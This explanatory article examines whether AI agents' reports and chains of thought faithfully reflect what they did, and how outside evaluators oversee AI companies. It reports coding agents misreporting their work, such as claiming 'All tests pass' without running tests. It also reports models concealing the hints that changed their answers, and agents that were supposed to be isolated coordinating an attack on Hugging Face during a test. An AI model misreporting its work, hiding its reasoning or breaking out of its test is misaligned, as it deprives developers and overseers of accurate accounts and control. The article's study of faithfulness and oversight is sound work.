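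Participants choosing whom to ask for advice picked the third adviser most often, 40 per cent of the time. Some may have wanted to hear the best case against their own view from an adviser who shared their values. But Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire what each person would favour, so some participants may have actually agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether anyone chose well.

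The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. Participants wanted none of the three advisers for 12 per cent of the tasks that involved only consulting one, and for 38 per cent of those in which the adviser would act on their behalf. Their caution was reasonable, because they knew which values each adviser appealed to but had no evidence of how well it would carry out a task.

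## AI agents that explain their own actions

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as programs for editing files. A developer might ask one to fix a fault in her company's payment software and then go to lunch. While she is away, the agent searches the code, changes several files and runs some commands. It then reports that it fixed the fault and that all the tests pass.

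The judges in the debate experiments had to decide whether an argument was right. The developer also has to find out what happened while she was away, and the easiest source is the agent's own message. She could read the full record of its actions, but that would take much of the time she hoped to save.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' messages with their actions, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent often writes a plan beforehand and usually writes a report at the end, while the software that runs it logs every action in between. Because the agent doesn't write the log, researchers can check the plan and the report against it.

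### What agents' reports leave out

The average report referred to about one in eleven of the actions in its session. This is partly ordinary summarising, since a typical session had 59 actions, too many to list in a message, and a typical report made four claims.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much a reader could learn from the report alone. They sorted actions into six types, such as reading files, editing them and running commands, and asked a language model to list the actions each report implied. They then scored the list against the log from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing and invented actions. The average score was 0.20. They had told the model not to guess at actions the report didn't imply, so even an accurate list based on a short report would score low. For example, if a report made four claims and the log contained 59 actions, a model that listed one correct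 action for each claim would score only 0.13. The low average therefore mostly confirms that the reports were short.

A short report does little harm if its claims are true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not measure how often the claims were true, because the language model they used to check them was too lenient. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support in the log for 67 per cent, while the researchers, checking by hand, found support for only 36 per cent. The sample came from claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, so the proportion of all claims that the log supports may be quite different.

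One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed only that it had checked which files had changed. These are claims about outcomes, which matter most to the developer, and she can't tell from the wording that anything is wrong.

A developer can't treat a report that leaves out many of the agent's actions as a warning about the code. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code than in other sessions.

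The agents dropped about 28 per cent of their planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to change the code later when an agent had departed from its plan, so the departures were not a bad sign in themselves. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that people use plans as a rough guide and make their actions sound more orderly when they describe them afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether agents' reports also make their actions sound closer to the plan than they were.

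Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, but only the first matches the log of what the agent did. The report's score is the share of its claims that match the plan minus the share that match the log, which here is 1 − ½ = ½. A positive score means the report matches the plan better than the log. Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, by about 0.77 between following a plan completely and abandoning it completely.

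Part of this rise is due to how the score works. The score can be positive only when an agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that fits the plan also fits the log. The trend is therefore weaker evidence that agents misreport what they did than it seems, although the report of tests that never ran is an example of this.

### Planting a hint

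Many agents also display their reasoning as they work, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The developer could read it to find out why the agent changed a particular file, but it helps her only if it is faithful to what produced the decision.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

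In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether two models would acknowledge a hint that had changed their answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In another part of the Anthropic study, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do noticeably better.

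These rates don't show that models have become more candid since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference partly to his more obvious hints and his broader standard for what counted as an acknowledgement, and thinks the model may also have changed.

How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the standard used. Young mainly used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Only the remaining cases went to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

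| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree most on cases where the model is given a professor's opinion. The model might mention the opinion, appear to work through the problem itself, and arrive at the professor's answer. The keyword search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a reader would still think the model had reached the answer independently. The stricter count, which excludes such cases, is better for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

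Even the stricter count has a weakness, because Young asked each question without a hint only once. A few answers might have changed even without the hint, and reasoning that never mentioned it would then have been accurate.

A person who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 29 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning and in none of the answers. The questions required only a choice between four options, so there was little reason to explain the choice in the answer. But an agent's closing message is also a final answer, and a developer who reads only that message could miss a consideration that is plain in the reasoning.

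### What other tests add

The hint test detects reasons that a model makes up to fit an answer it has already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that reasoning can be unfaithful in other ways that need different tests. For example, a model may need to write something before it can solve a problem, even though the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers can look for this by removing or altering steps and checking whether the answer gets worse. They can also reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. If the answers then get worse, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader couldn't see.

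No leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests, according to Davies and Bearman, but some have published partial results for their newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that observers were less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. The model could also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and in some situations its reasoning was less faithful than a previous model's. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still readable. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones.

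These findings are more believable than most company statements because two of the three are unfavourable to the company. They don't allow a fair comparison, though, because each company runs its own tests and outsiders usually can't repeat them. If a model can do a task without writing anything down, it may not need the reasoning it does write, so readers can be less sure that this reasoning shows what affected the result.

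### How a model adds 36 and 59

Another way to check an explanation is to examine the model's internal computation, as interpretability researchers do. One of their clearest examples comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

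The researchers found no sign of this method in the computation. One part of the model estimated the total at about 92. Another part worked out only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add in some other way during training. Its explanation soundly justifies the answer, and anyone who follows the steps will get 95. But it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a model that misjudges the size of the total could be 10 too high or too low.

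The model answered before it explained anything. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to get the answer. A plan or reasoning that an agent writes before acting is therefore more likely to be faithful than a report it writes afterwards, although the hint experiments show that reasoning written beforehand can also be misleading.

Anthropic's method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours, but an agent that takes 59 actions may read and write many thousands of words.

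### What researchers can read inside a model

More recent work shows how hard it is to move from sums to longer reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a DeepSeek model looking for security faults in computer programs. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the model's internal activity whether its reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a fault. The probes did this well, but classifiers that saw only the text did about equally well, so the probes may have detected only the words the model had just read.

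Li and colleagues then removed the pattern of activity that the probe associated with identifying a fault. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 programs, while removing random patterns changed it on 5 to 11. The pattern probably affected the verdict, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the hint test in which an authority recommended an answer. They could show which answers the hint had changed, but not how it had changed them. Seven different analyses of the model's internal activity found no compact mechanism behind the change, though the researchers note that one may still exist, or that the effect may be spread across much of the model.

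Faithful reasoning would not help much if the reader couldn't judge its quality. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models each program, a DeepSeek model's reasoning and verdict on it, and the correct answer. The panel rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed with human experts 42 per cent of the time. Rating every analysis as correct would have matched the experts 53 per cent of the time. In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that a particular character would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The panel accepted this unanimously, but human reviewers rejected it because every step of the program would have stopped at that character.

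### The case for holding agents to the human standard

People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons, as the shoppers who chose among identical stockings were, but an appeal court can still check the reasons a judge wrote down. So an agent's reasons should count for as much as a person's if they pass the same checks.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, asks AI agents for a record that other people can test, rather than an account of what they "really" computed. For every important choice, an agent should state what would have made it choose differently. Suppose an agent keeps the newer of two versions of a file. If it explains that the older version relied on a part of the program that no longer exists, a reviewer can open the older version and check. Saying only "I kept the newer version" would give her no way to test the choice.

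If the agent made up this reason, the reader has a chance of finding out. Lumbroso also proposes a test of the whole record, in which a second reader studies it, someone changes the circumstances, and the second reader predicts what the agent will do. If the predictions are usually right, the record is a good guide to the agent's behaviour, regardless of what happened inside the agent.

Lumbroso applies the standard to people too. Judges in Virginia used their discretion differently by race when offenders had the same risk score. The rules did not require the judges to record their individual reasons in a form others could assess, so only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. Such a record might have revealed less than he hopes, because the experiments on Chinese judges found that judges can give ordinary legal reasons for biased decisions. The prediction test would work better,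 but only if someone thought to change the offender's race.

His evidence that the approach works is mainly his own software projects, which he presents as illustrations. An experienced programmer with a capable model might have done just as well without such records.

### The testimony gap

Some philosophers deny that a machine can give reasons at all. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) starts from the widely held view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. In Sparrow and Flenady's version of this view, nobody can make sense of a machine feeling remorse or suffering punishment.

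Sparrow and Flenady combine this with the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what it is to claim something. Someone who says a thing is red commits herself to its being coloured and not green. She also takes on a duty to defend the claim if challenged, and others can criticise her if she can't. Making a claim is therefore an action for which the speaker is responsible. Since machines can't be responsible for their actions, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't make claims, and that their outputs give people no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for them.

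Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener may infer that something red is nearby, as she might from a light sensor. But she is relying on her own knowledge that the squawks match the colour, and she can't blame the parrot if it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think even fluent AI systems are like the parrot. When people seem to trust a machine, they are usually trusting the designer, manufacturer or regulator who vouched for it.

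Someone who vouches for a machine doesn't always need to explain how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. Jurors can rely on fingerprint examiners for much the same reason.

Sparrow and Flenady's argument is persuasive about claims that nobody checks. If the agent says that all the tests pass and the developer doesn't check, she needs either a person who will answer for the claim or evidence that such claims are usually true. The argument is less persuasive about reasons she can check herself, such as an input that is supposed to crash a program. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that once she has tried the input, she is the one making the claim. Even if that is true, the agent supplied what she needed to justify it.

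Sparrow and Flenady also warn against making people answer for outputs they had no means of judging. A company could make the developer formally responsible for everything the agent does by having her sign off on it. But if she has time to check only four of its 59 actions, her signature adds little evidence about the other 55, and blaming her for a mistake among them would be unfair.

### What stands behind a human expert

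A more practical objection is that an expert's reasons are backed by checks and incentives that an agent's reasons lack. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) notes that the credibility of human experts depends partly on peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. An engineer who falsely said she had run tests could lose her job if a colleague checked the log. An agent faces no such penalty, though the company that sells it could lose customers.

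People also have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong. The developer would expect a human colleague who wrote "All tests pass" to be telling the truth, because few engineers would lie about something so easy to check. She can't assume the same of an agent, so the same sentence may be poor evidence when an agent writes it.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, think agents can become trustworthy sources of knowledge. They leave open whether agents have beliefs or intentions and focus on what agents reliably do. They say an agent should be competent in its field, which developers would establish through tests supervised by experts. It should be truthful and admit the limits of its knowledge. Its conclusions should be falsifiable, stated so that others could show them to be wrong. On request, it should explain which tools it used, how it chose its sources, and what would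 change its conclusion.

They would also build substitutes for the institutions that support human experts. Agents could carry secure credentials showing who developed them and what they may do. When one agent asked another for information, both could log the exchange in a standard form, so an investigator could trace a false claim to its source. Agents would then be held to much the same standard as people, though different evidence would show whether they met it.

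This is a sensible way to divide the question, but nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning current models write out may be only a plausible story about an answer they had already reached. They also suggest that if agents come to know more than people about a subject, people should judge an agent's process by whether it is plausible, testable and consistent. A fluent but false account can easily be plausible and consistent, as the explanation about carrying the 1 was, so only testing is likely to expose it.

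### What the records of an attack revealed

AI agents are easier to investigate than human experts in one respect, because software can record every message they send and every action they take. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Such records mattered because the damage was evidence of a break-in, but not of who was responsible or why. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report.

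In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined what the agents had written and done. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody could have learned this from the state of Hugging Face's systems.

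The records also changed the likely explanation for the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on the test, but METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Securing the answers better would not prevent another attack by agents looking for something else.

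METR's conclusion about the aim is less certain than its count of the agents, since it presumably depends in part on reasoning that may not be faithful. The messages between agents are better evidence than an explanation written for a supervisor, because if one agent acted on another's message, that message helped cause what happened, even if it didn't give all the reasons.

Records are also of little use until someone reads them. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

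### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could investigate the attack only because OpenAI gave it access to the records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could watch models in training, talk to staff and see how the company used its models. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

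Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic was to pay for it, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is reasonable even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous, because readers of a favourable report could not tell whether the business relationship had affected it.

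On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had also given METR inside access. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what the information was.

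These terms are better than they might have been. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Other evaluators still have weaker rights. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access later.

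METR's staff are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture (basic design) of Anthropic's models. The last restriction could make it harder to judge whether agents' explanations are faithful. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see both the raw reasoning and the relevant parts of the architecture, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who saw only the text might not know how much reasoning it left out. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share such details if they were highly relevant to a risk, but that leaks are a serious danger.

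UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The access is comparable, but bank inspectors work for a regulator that can compel a bank to answer, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in late September commits them to external auditors, but it is voluntary, and the companies still choose their auditors.
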